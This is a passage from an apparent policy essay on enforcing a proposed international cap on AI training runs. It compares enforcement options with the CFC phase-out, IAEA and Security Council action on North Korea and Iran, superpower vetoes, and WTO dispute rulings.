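But Russia was almost five years late in ending CFC production. The delay did limited damage because each tonne of CFCs added only a little to a total that had built up over decades. Russian factories could also switch to substitutes. With a forbidden training run, there might be no time to bring the developer back into compliance, and the developer might have no substitute for the run.

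### North Korea, Iran and the Security Council

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, has no army and little power to punish anyone itself. When it can't resolve a serious violation, its board can report the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council in April 1993, after the country refused a special inspection. A month later the Council asked North Korea to reconsider its decision to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but imposed no sanctions. A 1994 agreement with the United States delayed the weapons program by freezing plutonium production for eight years. The Council imposed broad sanctions only in October 2006, after North Korea had tested a bomb, which was too late to prevent it from building one.

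Iran's case looks more like graduated sanctions. An opposition group exposed secret nuclear sites in 2002, and the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council first demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, then imposed sanctions that December and tightened them over the next few years. Most of them ended after Iran accepted limits on its programme in 2015. A penalty that a government can escape by complying gives it a reason to comply, and Iran did so for a time. But the United States abandoned the deal in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the limits.

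In June 2025 the board again found Iran in violation of its obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. Scher and colleagues cite these strikes as a precedent for Article XII. They also cite Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian centrifuges and was reportedly built by the United States and Israel.

More than four years passed between the exposure of Iran's nuclear sites and the first UN sanctions. A slow response could still make a difference because building and running an enrichment plant takes years. A large computing site could finish a forbidden training run in days, so an AI agency that referred its gravest cases to the Security Council would usually be asking for punishment after the run had ended, and either the United States or China could veto the request.

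### Who can punish a country with a veto

Neither North Korea nor Iran had a vote in the Security Council, but under the MIRI draft the United States and China could each veto findings against themselves. If American inspectors found a forbidden run in China, China could prevent the Council from declaring a violation, ordering extra monitoring or demanding the hardware. The United States could still impose its own sanctions or attack, because Article XII requires no prior approval. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but the United States could veto any finding against itself.

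The veto therefore removes the mildest responses in the cases where they matter most, but leaves the most dangerous ones available. Two nuclear powers would need a reliable way to punish small offences before resorting to those dangerous responses, and the draft gives them no way to do this without the offender's consent.

The threat of force is also weaker than it looks. Suppose a government would lose 10,000 units in an attack but sees only a one in a thousand chance that its rival would risk war. Its expected loss is then 10 units, so a certain loss of 50 would deter it five times as much. Companies in the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan might be able to cause such a loss by withholding equipment, memory or new chips, even though their governments have no vote on the Council. This would hurt either superpower, but only gradually, because the offender would keep the chips it already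 had.

Either superpower could also retaliate against a breach by resuming its own training. This threat, the grim trigger again, might deter a rival that wanted the cap to survive. But if the danger is real, carrying out the threat would add a second forbidden project to the first.

Trade law offers a better model for ordinary disputes. A World Trade Organization (WTO) ruling takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it, so the losing country can't block it alone. The winner may eventually impose retaliatory tariffs. In 2003 the United States withdrew tariffs on imported steel after a WTO ruling left it facing more than $2 billion in European retaliation. Governments could agree in advance that a technical panel's finding would bring a fixed response, such as extra inspectors or a temporary loss of new chips, unless both superpowers voted to stop it.

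Even that protection has limits. The United States later blocked the appointment of judges to the WTO's appeals body, which lost the ability to hear new cases in December 2019. A superpower could block appointments to a technical panel in the same way, so the panel's members would need to keep their seats until they are replaced. In the gravest cases, the response would have to take effect without a ruling. The MIRI draft's rule that unverified chips must be shut down comes closest to this, provided the shutdown does not depend on the government under suspicion.
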